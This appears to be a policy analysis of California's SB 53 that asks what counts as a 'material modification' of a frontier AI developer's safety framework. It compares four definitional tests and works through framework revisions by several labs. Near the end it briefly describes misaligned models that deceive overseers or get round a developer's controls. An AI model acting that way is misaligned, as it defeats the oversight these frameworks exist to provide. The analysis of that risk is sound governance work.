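Google DeepMind's third framework illustrates the gap. In the second version, the company promised to update its safety case (the argument and evidence that a model's risk is acceptable) by trying to break the model's safeguards and revising its account of the threats. In the third, it says that the safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the change, so outsiders can only guess whether routine updates had produced little of value or the company wanted to do less work.

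If the company had given a reason, readers could have evaluated it. For example, if it had said that routine updates never changed a decision, journalists could have asked how many updates it had done, and a later incident might have proved the claim wrong. Bommasani and colleagues expect useful disclosure to include the motivation for a decision, the evidence for it, and its costs and benefits. SB 53 requires only "a justification", which could leave out the evidence and the costs.

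A company can also give misleading reasons. Bommasani and colleagues describe how tobacco companies publicly emphasised uncertainty about the link between smoking and disease while their own research confirmed the link. They conclude from this that transparency is not enough without independent verification. SB 53's prohibition on false statements helps against lies, but a developer can still mislead readers with a true reason that wasn't the decisive one. For example, it might cite the cost of a test without mentioning that a competitor had just released a better model.

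For these reasons, it is too strong to say that outsiders can tell whether a developer has learned something or is loosening its commitments once it explains a change. An explanation does narrow the dispute. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it published its reasoning, so readers could argue about whether the reasoning was sound instead of guessing what it was. Stelling and colleagues, who criticise other developers for unexplained changes, treat this revision as proof that a developer can revise its framework more openly.

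### What attackers and rivals could learn

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that transparency has drawbacks for security and competition. They recommend that disclosure have a clear purpose and that, in some cases, only a government agency or a certified auditor see the information.

The security objection is strong for some commitments and weak for others. An attacker could benefit from learning which systems no longer protect a company's model weights, but would gain little from learning that the company now evaluates its models every six months. The state laws address this concern through redaction rules, but those rules don't settle whether a developer may withhold the fact that a protection has become weaker.

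A law that makes every developer announce when it loosens its framework could lead competitors to loosen theirs. Stelling and colleagues report that several frameworks measure risk partly by comparison with other companies' models. Google DeepMind's third framework, for example, lets the company justify a release by showing that its model adds little risk beyond what competitors have already created. Under such a rule, when one developer weakens its safeguards, the standard falls for the others. A public announcement might also help a rival's executives argue internally that they can no longer afford a costly safeguard.

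Developers use similar reasoning to argue for flexibility. According to Stelling and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a developer whose competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. This supports letting developers revise their frameworks, but they could still be required to explain the revisions. Someone who accepts the Forum's point might even want more disclosure, since a developer that loosens its standards because of a competitor should be able to name the competitor and the safeguard.

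Industry has not consistently opposed the law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after technology companies lobbied them. OpenAI opposed the bill, but in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This change of position makes it harder to argue that the existing duties are too heavy for a large developer.

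### Whether explaining restrains

The argument's most ambitious claim is that developers will behave differently because they know they will have to explain themselves. Bommasani and colleagues expect public and verified disclosure to create a "race to the top". A company that departs from good practice would stand out and attract scrutiny, which would give each company a stronger reason to keep up.

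Critics could argue that if every material revision requires a public justification, a developer may put off small improvements or save them for one large revision, which would be harder to follow. Anthropic's behaviour gives little support to this worry. It issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026, while SB 53 was in force. Its Frontier Compliance Framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, according to the changelog that Zhu examined. But Anthropic is only one company, and it had published detailed accounts of its revisions before the law required any. A developer without that habit might find the duty more burdensome.

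It is harder to show that the duty prevents bad revisions. Bommasani and colleagues concede that the effects of transparency are "often difficult to measure as they are diffuse and indirect", and rely mainly on historical cases. Their tobacco and ExxonMobil examples support the view that companies that privately know of a danger may mislead the public when nobody makes them disclose it. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. Neither case shows that a company becomes more careful when it has to explain its policies.

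The tobacco case is also a warning about weak disclosure rules. The first US regulation, in 1966, required cigarette packets to carry a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied for that line in place of a stronger warning, which Bommasani and colleagues believe would have changed smoking behaviour more. Tobacco companies were not held fully to account until lawsuits exposed their internal documents. The 1998 settlement cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years. A one-sentence justification for dropping an AI safeguard could likewise satisfy the law without giving readers much to act on.

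Seat belts are the clearest success in the same report. Bommasani and colleagues cite an official estimate that they have saved more than 8,900 lives a year in the United States over the past four decades. But the government achieved this by requiring carmakers to install them, so the example supports minimum standards of the kind ARI wants more than it supports disclosure.

Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI developers often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, has had mixed results. In 2024 it covered 14 major developers, and Bommasani and colleagues report average scores of 47% for transparency about risks and 31% for transparency about mitigations. Zhu notes that transparency, as measured by the index,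 improved at first and then declined. The decline suggests that reputation alone may not keep companies transparent for long, which is a reason to make disclosure compulsory, but it doesn't show whether compulsory disclosure would make them safer.

In the closest thing to a direct test, Zhu compared framework revisions from before and after SB 53 took effect and found that developers did not become better at identifying material changes in their accounts. Before the law took effect, 78% of changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, compared with 72% afterwards. The fall is in the direction supporters would predict, but it is small and may have more to do with which companies happened to revise their frameworks than with the law. The later group includes Meta, Microsoft and Naver, none of which had a revision in the earlier group.

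## Definitions of a material change

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and justify a "material modification" to its safety framework, but the statute does not define the phrase. There are at least four ways to define it:

- Edit test: a change is material if it goes beyond typography.
- Reader test, from US securities law: a change is material if a reasonable reader would consider it important.
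- Effect test, from nuclear regulation: a change is material if it makes a safety plan less effective or an accident more likely.
- Commitment test, from Zhu's study of framework revisions: a change is material if it alters what the developer has committed itself to do.

These tests can give different results for ordinary edits. Suppose a framework contains this promise: "Before each release, we will have an outside laboratory test the model for dangerous capabilities, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. We will publish the results and withhold any model that fails." In the next version, the developer promises to publish only "a summary of the results". The edit is material under the edit test and the commitment test. It probably isn't material under the effect test, because no model has become more dangerous. Whether it is material under the reader test depends on who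 the reader is.

### The gap in the statute

SB 53 lets developers decide when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, but they must state this threshold in their frameworks. They don't have to state when the framework itself has changed enough to need a justification. AGORA's copy of the statute lists update criteria among the topics a framework must cover, but those criteria determine when a developer revises its framework, not which revisions it must justify.

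A developer could still define "material modification" in its framework. It would then have to follow that definition, but a court would not have to accept one narrower than the statute's meaning.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. Zhu found that this wording follows the statute almost word for word, so it doesn't settle what the statute means. A January 2026 article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, describes the duty as one to report "major changes". Taken literally, that is a higher bar than the statute's, since a change can be important without being major. The article also advises companies' lawyers to define key terms that the Act leaves undefined, such as "discover". The advice applies equally to "material modification".

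Two parts of the statute suggest different tests for materiality. In its findings, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", which favours a test that different people would apply in the same way. The section containing the 30-day rule also prohibits any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk. That phrase closely resembles the language of securities law, where materiality depends on a reasonable person's judgement.

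### Counting every edit

Under the edit test, any difference between two versions of a framework is material unless it affects only spelling, punctuation or layout. Software can do most of the comparison, and nobody has to decide whether an edit is important. A developer therefore can't avoid the duty to disclose by persuading itself that a weakened promise is a minor clarification.

The test needs exceptions because every new version has a new version number and date, so every revision would otherwise be material. Zhu's comparison of versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy illustrates how many other edits the test would count as material. Anthropic's redline marked edits to 15 passages. Six were editorial, including the new version number, the date and the changelog entry. The other nine produced five material changes under Zhu's definition.

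The edit test can also miss material changes. Deleting a comma can change which models a sentence covers. A developer that promises to protect its model weights "as described in our security policy" can also weaken that policy without editing the framework.

The legal objection to this test is that it makes the word "material" redundant, and courts usually avoid reading a statute that way. New York's lawmakers also added the word deliberately, whereas the EU Code omits it.

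### The reasonable reader

In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a US securities case, a shareholder complained that a company had left important facts out of a document asking shareholders to vote on an acquisition. The Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available to that shareholder.

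The court rejected a lower standard, under which a fact was material if a shareholder *might* consider it important. It worried that companies afraid of being sued would bury shareholders in trivial information. Similarly, if a developer publishes a justification for every reworded sentence in its safety framework, readers may overlook its justification for dropping a safeguard.

*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the test to events that might never happen. Shareholders sued Basic, a manufacturer, because it had publicly denied being in merger talks when it was, and they had sold their shares before the merger became public. The court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Lawyers often summarise this as probability times magnitude, although the court described balancing the two rather than multiplying them.

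This rule is useful for frameworks because many commitments apply only if a model becomes much more dangerous. Suppose a developer deletes a promise to stop training any model that can copy itself to other computers and resist being shut down. If its current models are far from having that ability, the developer could say the deletion makes no practical difference. *Basic* requires weighing the low probability against how bad the outcome could be.

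For example, suppose a weaker safeguard raises the yearly chance of an incident causing $1 billion in damage (roughly SB 53's threshold for catastrophic property damage) from 1% to 1.2%. The expected extra loss is 0.002 × $1 billion, or $2 million a year. By contrast, publishing a routine report a week late is certain to have some effect, but it may cause no loss. Nobody can estimate these probabilities with much confidence, but the reader test doesn't require precise figures, because the question is only whether a reasonable person would consider the change important.

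That person is harder to identify for a safety framework than in a securities case, which involves an investor deciding whether to buy, sell or vote. A safety framework has many kinds of readers, who make different decisions. An auditor would consider almost any change to a promise important. A company that builds products on the model might care only about safeguards that affect its own customers. Members of the public bear some of the risk but may have no decision to make.

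Whether a change is material is most plausibly judged from the perspective of an informed outsider who is deciding whether to rely on the developer's management of catastrophic risk. SB 53's findings mention both the government and the public as audiences for disclosure, and both have to make that decision in some form. This reader would know what a capability threshold is and notice when "will" became "may", but would have no inside knowledge of the company. They would probably care that the developer now publishes only a summary of its test results, because a summary is harder to check.

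The reader test and the commitment test would often give the same answer, because such an attentive reader would find most changed promises important. The reader test is broader in one respect. The reader would also want to know if a developer revised its description of how dangerous its current models are, even if no commitment changed.

The "total mix" part of the test suits safety frameworks less well. Suppose a developer's chief executive told an interviewer that the company would stop publishing full test results, and the company later edited its framework to match. The developer could argue that the edit was immaterial because it added little to what the public already knew. That reasoning makes sense for share prices, which can absorb news from any source, but less so for a document that is supposed to tell people what the developer has promised. A regulator that adopted the reader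 test should therefore compare the new framework only with the old one.

### The effect on safety

Operators of US nuclear plants also write safety documents that they must follow and sometimes revise. Under two Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rules, whether an operator needs permission for a change depends on the change's effect.

The first rule, 10 CFR 50.54(q), covers emergency plans. An operator can change its plan without prior approval if the change does not reduce the plan's effectiveness and the plan still meets the NRC's standards. A change reduces effectiveness if it leaves the operator less able to perform an emergency planning function. The parallel rule for newer reactor designs defines such a function as a capability or resource necessary to prepare for and respond to a radiological emergency.

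For example, a plan might require two people on every shift who can judge how serious an emergency is. Changing the two people's job title would not reduce the plan's effectiveness, but cutting the requirement to one person probably would, because nobody could take over if that person were injured. Draft guidance from the NRC treats "change" and "reduction in effectiveness" as separate terms, since a plan can change without becoming less effective.

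A regulator could adapt this rule to AI by listing the functions of a safety framework, such as finding dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights, blocking misuse and stopping a release when safeguards are inadequate. A change would be material if it left the developer less able to perform any of these functions.

The second rule, 10 CFR 50.59, covers the plant itself and its operating procedures. As eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* sets it out, an operator first asks whether a modification affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or an evaluation showing that the function will work. If it does, the operator applies eight criteria. It needs a licence amendment before making a change that would do any of the following:

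- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident that the operator has already analysed, or in the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in equipment important to safety (four criteria)
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a new result (two criteria)
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material
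- depart from the method of evaluation behind the plant's design or safety analysis

The phrase "more than a minimal increase" dates from the current rule (Federal Register, 1999). The previous rule covered any increase in probability or consequences. To apply the current rule, an operator has to know the risk before and after the change and how large a difference is acceptable.

NRC staff proposed treating an increase in consequences as minimal if it used up no more than 10% of the gap between the plant's calculated value and the regulatory limit, unless a stricter guideline applied. For example, if an operator calculated that an accident would expose people to 5 units of radiation and the limit was 25, the gap would be 20, so a change could raise the calculated exposure by up to 2 units and still count as minimal. Staff and industry agreed on the 10% figure, but the NRC's advisory committee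 complained that it lacked sufficient justification.

Small increases can also accumulate. Under 50.59, an operator compares each new change with a safety report that already includes its earlier ones. If each change uses up 10% of the remaining gap, less than half the original gap is left after seven changes (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48), although each was minimal on its own. A developer could similarly weaken its framework substantially in small steps, none of them material on its own, unless it had to compare each version with the last one it had publicly justified.

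AI developers usually lack the figures that this calculation requires. A nuclear operator has a safety analysis that lists possible accidents and estimates their consequences. An AI developer would need comparable estimates, such as the probability that a terrorist group builds a biological weapon with help from the developer's model, both with and without a particular safeguard. Stelling and colleagues recommended that developers state how much risk they will accept. That would set a limit, but developers would still have to estimate how close they were to it.

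Two of the eight criteria avoid this problem. An operator can tell whether it has altered a design limit or departed from a method of evaluation without calculating the probability of an accident. The equivalents in an AI framework would be raising a capability threshold or replacing the test for it. The nuclear rule exempts some changes to a method if the results are conservative or essentially the same. Under a similar rule, a developer that replaced a test could avoid the duty by showing that the new test was at least as strict.

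The NRC is now considering changes to both rules. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposed rule from July 2026, would let operators use quantitative risk results to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of malfunctions. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC's chairman hoped the commission would consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A separate proposal for emergency plans, NRC's *Transformative Change to 10 CFR 50.54(q)*, would drop the reduction-in-effectiveness test. Operators could make any change without prior approval but would have to report each one.

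The nuclear rules use the effect test to decide which changes need approval, but they require disclosure of other changes too. Under 50.59, an operator that makes a change without an amendment must keep a written evaluation explaining why the change didn't need one. At least every 24 months, it must also send the NRC a brief description of such changes, with a summary of each evaluation. SB 53 doesn't require developers to record why they considered a change immaterial. If California borrowed only the effect test, a developer could decide that an edit had no effect on safety without having to disclose its reasoning.

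The effect test also misses changes that make a developer less accountable without directly making its models more dangerous. Publishing a summary instead of full results is one example. Ending an outside audit might be another, if the developer could argue that the auditors had never found anything.

### Changes to a commitment

Zhu looks at what the developer has promised rather than measuring risk. The method begins with a list of the commitments in the old framework, taken from sentences whose subject is the developer or someone in a named internal role. The list excludes definitions, descriptions of risks, other people's obligations and reports of past tests.

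Zhu then looks for each commitment's counterpart in the new framework, meaning the passage that covers the same kind of practice and the same object. Moving a commitment to another section doesn't break the match. A change is material if it alters at least one of six dimensions, which the promise at the start of this section can illustrate:

| Dimension | Example of a material change |
|---|---|
| Scope | "each release" becomes "each major release" |
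| Threshold or trigger | "any model that fails" becomes "any model that fails twice" |
| Actor | "an outside laboratory" becomes "our safety team" |
| Strength of obligation | "we will have" becomes "we aim to have" |
| Disclosure scope | "the results" becomes "a summary of the results" |
| Consequence | "withhold any model that fails" becomes "add safeguards to any model that fails" |

To judge the strength of an obligation, Zhu uses a ladder with four rungs:

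1. "must", "will", "commit to" or a present-tense statement of practice
2. "intend to", "aim to" or "expect to"
3. "may", "could" or "consider"
4. "recommend" or "encourage"

Replacing "must" with "will" is immaterial because both words are on the top rung, but replacing "will" with "expect to" is material. The person applying the ladder still has to read the whole sentence. For example, "We will consider outside testing" contains "will", but the developer has promised only to think about it, so it presumably belongs on the third rung.

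Zhu treats every item in a list that follows the word "including" as part of the promise, so dropping one is a material change. If the list follows "for example", "e.g." or "such as", the items are only illustrations, and dropping one is immaterial as long as the underlying rule stays the same. The sample promise uses "including", so the developer has to test for help with cyberattacks. If the promise had said "such as help with cyberattacks", the developer could delete those words without making a material change.

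The rule draws on a convention of legal interpretation, which Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner describe in *Reading Law* (2012), that "include" introduces a list that may not be complete. Zhu reasons that even an incomplete list guarantees the items it names. But people who write company policies may not choose between "including" and "such as" so carefully. A developer that knew the rule could also write "such as" throughout its framework and remain free to change its examples.

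Zhu considered three other definitions and rejected them:

- Counting every textual edit would mix rewording with changes of obligation and inflate the total.
- Scoring each version against an outside standard, such as the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used, would measure how good a framework is. It would not identify changes to individual commitments, and it would miss any commitment that the criteria didn't cover.
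- Looking only at the strength of obligations would miss changes of scope, actor and consequence, which made up most of the material changes in the frameworks that Zhu studied.

The test seems fairly consistent. When Zhu had a language model repeat the coding three times, the runs agreed on materiality with a score of 0.92 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two other models scored 0.94 and 1.00 against Zhu's codes on a sample of 50 items. On the 249 disputed entries, a fresh round of coding matched Zhu's materiality decisions 93% of the time but scored only 0.43, partly because nearly all of those changes were material, which made chance agreement high. No other person coded the changes independently, so nobody knows how often a developer's lawyer and a critic of the company would agree.

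The test also doesn't account for the size of a change. Extending a testing interval by one day counts as a material change, and so does abandoning a promise to stop training dangerous models. Someone applying the test could also overlook a changed definition. If a developer narrowed its definition of "release" to exclude limited trials, every promise using the word would cover less, even though the edited sentence was not itself a commitment.

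### From single commitments to the whole framework

The commitment test applies to one promise at a time, while SB 53 refers to a material modification of the framework, a mismatch Zhu acknowledges. Using the test to enforce the statute would require a further rule for when changes to individual promises make the whole revision material.

Under the simplest rule, one material change to a commitment is enough to require disclosure. This fits the statute's wording reasonably well. A developer that makes "a material modification" must publish a justification for "that modification", which suggests that a single revision could contain several modifications. The rule also fits the statute's purpose, because any change to a promise changes the developer's legal obligations.

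This rule would cover almost every revision. Zhu traced thirteen in detail and found at least one material change in each, although one of xAI's revisions in February 2025 contained only one. A developer could fairly object that an edit can be material to a sentence without being material to a document with dozens of promises. In securities law, a fact is material only if it matters to the investor's decision, not just to one line of the accounts.

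A regulator could meet that objection by treating a revision as material only if it changes a certain share of the framework's commitments. But if the threshold were 10% and a framework had 60 commitments, a developer could abandon its promise to withhold dangerous models and change four other promises without having to justify anything. It could also stay below the threshold by dividing a large revision into several small ones. Counting sections instead wouldn't help much, because developers choose where their sections begin and end, so the result would depend partly on formatting. Zhu grouped 392 material changes from eight revisions into 170 section-level units, but did so to measure how well developers had described their changes.

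A better compromise would combine the commitment test with the nuclear rule on records. Any material change to a commitment would make the revision material by default. A developer that thought a particular change, such as the one-day extension, was too small to matter could leave it undisclosed, but would have to write down its reasons and keep them for the attorney general or an auditor.

### Whether stronger promises count

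The word "modification" covers both strengthening and weakening a promise. Zhu counts both as material, along with new commitments. The nuclear rules require approval only for changes that could make things worse.

The main argument for excluding improvements from the definition is that extra paperwork may lead developers to delay them. But disclosure would add little work, because developers have to publish their current framework anyway and could justify most improvements in a sentence or two.

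Excluding improvements would also require someone to decide which changes are improvements, which can be difficult, as with Anthropic's move to six-month testing. When a change strengthens a framework in some ways and weakens it in others, Zhu records it as a weakening and flags it as mixed. If improvements were exempt, developers would have a reason to classify unclear changes as improvements.

Auditors and employees also need to know about stronger promises so that they can notice violations. Securities law likewise covers good news. The plaintiffs in *Basic* had sold their shares without knowing about merger talks, which were good news for shareholders.

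The definition should probably cover changes that strengthen a framework as well as those that weaken it, but developers should justify a weakening more fully. A developer that adds a test might only need to name the risk that prompted it, while one that removes a test should explain what the test had shown, what will replace it and why the remaining protection is adequate.

### What each test requires

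The four tests require very different things of whoever applies them, whether a company lawyer, an auditor or a state official.

| Test | Information needed | Judgement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Edit test | Both versions of the framework | Whether a difference is only typographical |
| Reader test | Both versions, an agreed description of the reader and, for promises about future models, a rough idea of probability and harm | Whether that reader would probably consider the change important |
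| Effect test | Both versions, knowledge of how the safeguards work in practice and an estimate of risk before and after the change | Whether the change makes a safeguard less effective or raises risk by more than a minimal amount |
| Commitment test (Zhu) | Both versions, any companion documents and a set of coding rules | Which old and new promises correspond, and whether any of the six dimensions has changed |

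## Hard cases for the definitions

The edit, reader, effect and commitment tests give different results for some edits that developers have made. Microsoft, for example, now promises to review its framework every twelve months instead of every six, which matters under some of the tests and hardly at all under others. Other revisions move a promise to a different document or put new text under an old version number. Some changes involve no edit. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and OpenAI replied that the group had misread an ambiguous passage. The edit and commitment tests compare an old text with a new one, so they can't detect a new reading of unchanged text.

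### Four changes of wording

The table shows how each test would probably treat four edits. Google DeepMind and OpenAI made their edits before SB 53 took effect, so the results don't imply that either company broke the law.

| Edit | Edit test | Reader test | Effect test | Commitment test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind loosens its threshold for AI-accelerated research | Material | Material | Probably material | Material |
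| Microsoft halves the frequency of its framework reviews | Material | Doubtful | Probably immaterial | Material |
| Meta replaces "do not release" with "deploy with mitigations" | Material | Material | Depends on how well the mitigations work | Material |
| OpenAI exempts many derived models from additional safety measures | Material | Probably material | Depends on whether OpenAI would notice a more capable derived model | Material |

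The second version of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The third version, of September 2025, requires the model to have "been used" in this way and replaces the 2020-2024 baseline with "historical rates". Zhu counts the edit as a weakening because the threshold lost its only number. This is hard to reconcile with Zhu's own rule that a developer can drop an illustration introduced by "e.g." without making a material change.

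A better reason to call the edit material is that it raises the threshold. The old wording covered a model that could greatly accelerate research, even if nobody had yet used it to do so. Under the new wording, DeepMind can wait until the acceleration has happened. The edit is therefore probably material under the effect test too.

The new baseline could instead lower the threshold. Suppose AI progress ran at 10 units a year from 2020 to 2024 but averaged only 5 over a longer period. Double the recent rate would be 20 units a year, but double the long-run rate would be only 10. DeepMind described its definitions as "sharpened", and it is at least easier to observe what a model has done than to judge what it could do. But "historical rates" is vaguer than a named period, because readers can't tell which years DeepMind will use.

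xAI's December 2025 framework allowed deployment only if a model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. In June 2026, xAI replaced this figure with general criteria for acceptable risk. Removing the figure was material under the commitment test because it was the rule itself rather than an example.

Microsoft used to promise "an explicit discussion" every six months of how its framework might need to improve. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months. The change is material under the commitment test because Microsoft now promises less frequent discussions. It probably isn't material under the effect test, because a discussion doesn't block an attack or protect a model's weights. However, the longer interval could delay a repair. If flaws appear at random times and nobody looks for them between reviews, the average wait for a review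 rises from three months to six.

An informed outsider might not care much that Microsoft moved from six-month to yearly reviews, since SB 53 and the EU Code require a yearly review. Microsoft said it made the change to align with its regulatory obligations. But those obligations are a minimum, and the company could have met them while keeping its six-month promise.

Meta's old and new passages on high-risk models are closer in meaning than their headings, which suggest a reversal. The old framework's instruction for a high-risk model was "do not release", but it also required Meta to reduce the risk to a moderate level, which suggests that Meta could then release the model. The April 2026 text lets Meta deploy a high-risk model outside the company only with strong evidence that its safeguards withstand attack and reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Zhu records the edit as a weakening that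 also contains some strengthening.

Meta could argue under the effect test that no high-risk model reaches the public under either version. A critic could answer that staff who wanted to release such a model once had to overcome a written instruction not to, whereas now they have to show that their safeguards are good enough. Whether this makes an accident more likely depends on how honestly and competently Meta judges its own evidence, which we can't determine from either text. The reader test is easier to apply here, because anyone relying on Meta's framework would want to know that its stated response to high risk had changed.

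OpenAI made its edit in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which says that some models made from an existing one "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures". The exemption covers models that OpenAI distils (trains to imitate a larger model), fine-tunes (trains further) or quantises (stores at lower numerical precision to cut costs). It applies only if the original model was below the High threshold and OpenAI has no reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

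The footnote isn't phrased as a commitment, since its grammatical subject is "models" and not OpenAI. Zhu still counts it as a weakening, which is sensible because it limits which models OpenAI's other promises cover. Anyone applying the commitment test therefore has to check exemptions as well as promises.

The exemption is often harmless. A quantised copy is unlikely to be more dangerous than the original, and testing each copy from scratch would waste effort. Fine-tuning is riskier because it can add skills. The framework's examples of what it covers include distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but OpenAI may need to test a model to discover such an increase. No one can apply the effect test without knowing how OpenAI decides which derived models to examine more closely.

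### New labels and new locations

Meta published version 1.1 of its first framework in February 2025 and replaced the file in March without changing the version number. According to Zhu, Meta deleted "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covered. The framework therefore no longer covered models that only equalled the best existing ones. Meta also changed the trigger for its promise not to release a model from one based on "a catastrophic outcome" to one based on "a threat scenario".

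The change of scope is material under the edit, reader and commitment tests because it affects every promise in the document. Under the effect test, whether it is material depends on how Meta's models compare with its competitors' models. The deletion could take most of Meta's models out of the framework if they usually match the best rival model without surpassing it, but it changes little if they are usually ahead.

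Zhu describes two of the nine replacements that kept the same label as material, but the accompanying list marks two passages, both in Meta's file. Most of the other differences were trivial, such as the spelling of a contributor's surname.

The tests give different results for one harmless-looking replacement. In August 2025, two days after publishing a new framework, xAI removed "AISI", presumably Britain's AI Security Institute, from a list of organisations that had helped it choose topics for its biological-weapons filter. The list describes past work, so the deletion does not count under the commitment test. But an outsider who trusted the filter partly because a government body had contributed might well consider the deletion important.

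The version label makes no difference to any of the tests, but it can affect which texts a developer compares. Suppose a developer narrows its framework without changing the version number and later publishes version 2. If it compares version 2 only with the narrowed file, it will never mention the narrowing. A definition can prevent this by treating every published file as a separate version, whatever the developer calls it. This adds little work, since the developer can dismiss a spelling correction in one line.

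A new title raises the opposite problem, because a developer could claim that it had withdrawn one document and published another, and so had modified nothing. When Meta published version 2 of its Frontier AI Framework in April 2026, it renamed it the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The new name altered no promise, so it would count as a modification only under a strict edit test. Meta didn't claim that the framework was a new document, and its changelog compares the two versions. Another developer might be tempted to make that claim after such a large rewrite, since 57 of the 81 material changes that Zhu found in Meta's revision were new commitments. A document that replaces a framework should count as a modification of it.

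Deciding what to do is harder when part of a framework moves to another document. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to say that the company would develop plans to audit its security programme. Anthropic expected the audits to include independent validation of its threat models, checks on a sample of its security controls, and tests by renowned outside experts. It dropped this passage when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its Frontier Compliance Framework now contains a shorter one, which says that the company regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed.

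Zhu first coded the audit commitment as "removed", then changed the code to "relocated" after three repeat runs all found a match in the compliance framework. Either code is defensible. The new passage is in the present tense, which puts it on the top rung of Zhu's ladder, one above the earlier "we expect". It may also have more legal force, because Anthropic wrote the compliance framework to satisfy legislation. But it doesn't mention the sample of controls or the validation of threat models.

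The timing of the move is also uncertain. The passage that Zhu matched comes from the compliance framework of July 2026, five months after the rewrite. Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosted them, so outsiders can't check whether the framework contained the audit commitment during those five months.

### Which document the duty covers

Moving a promise from one document to another is immaterial under the effect test if the developer's practice stays the same, but material under the commitment test as Zhu applies it, even if the promise still stands. Under SB 53, the answer also depends on whether both documents count as the developer's framework, which the statute leaves unclear.

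The legal duty could apply to either of two OpenAI documents, the Preparedness Framework or the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*. Announcing the newer one in May, OpenAI (2026) said it explains how the company's practices align with legal requirements such as California's and the EU's, and that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* defines loss of control in terms close to the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, which makes it the obvious candidate for the legal duty.

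If the duty covered only this newer document, everyone would know which text to watch. But OpenAI could change a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, on which the newer document builds, without having to justify the change. Covering every document that deals with catastrophic risk would prevent this. It would also bring voluntary policies under the law, and a developer might respond by publishing fewer of them.

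A compromise would cover the compliance document and anything it relies on to describe what the developer will do. This fits the statute's definition of a framework, which refers to protocols, not a single file. It would exclude voluntary promises that the compliance document doesn't rely on. But people will argue about what counts as reliance. OpenAI says its newer document applies "relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework, and someone would have to decide which parts those are.

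Keeping two documents also means they can differ for a while. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research in the Responsible Scaling Policy on 8 July 2026 and made the matching change in the compliance framework on 24 July, so for sixteen days it had two wordings of the same threshold. An employee checking whether a model had crossed the threshold during that time would have needed to know which wording to use.

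### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI did so as a precaution because the model had passed all three of the company's indicative tests.

The Preparedness Framework has a table that lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. For a model with High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protections against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts on its own against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving its overseers. The requirement has no further condition, but according to the risk column, a model able to get round OpenAI's controls could do serious damage "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human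 direction.

Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model with both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law.

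OpenAI had already explained its reading in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model. It said it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was ambiguous, and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. The choice of reading mattered in practice because, as OpenAI acknowledged, its after-the-fact monitoring of internal use would not be adequate for the kind of safeguards report that internal deployment risks call for.

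Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this ability and relied on substitutes, though it said its internal experts had confirmed the results. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so Nolan's reporting amounts to an allegation and a denial.

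The wording favours the critics somewhat. The neighbouring requirements on misuse and security plainly apply to every model with High cybersecurity capability, and the requirement on misalignment has the same form. OpenAI's best argument is that the safeguards are labelled "risk-specific" in the column's heading, so a condition on the risk could also limit the safeguard. Another table in the framework doesn't resolve the matter. Its entry on long-range autonomy requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capability in any tracked category, which could mean every such model or only those that also have long-range autonomy.

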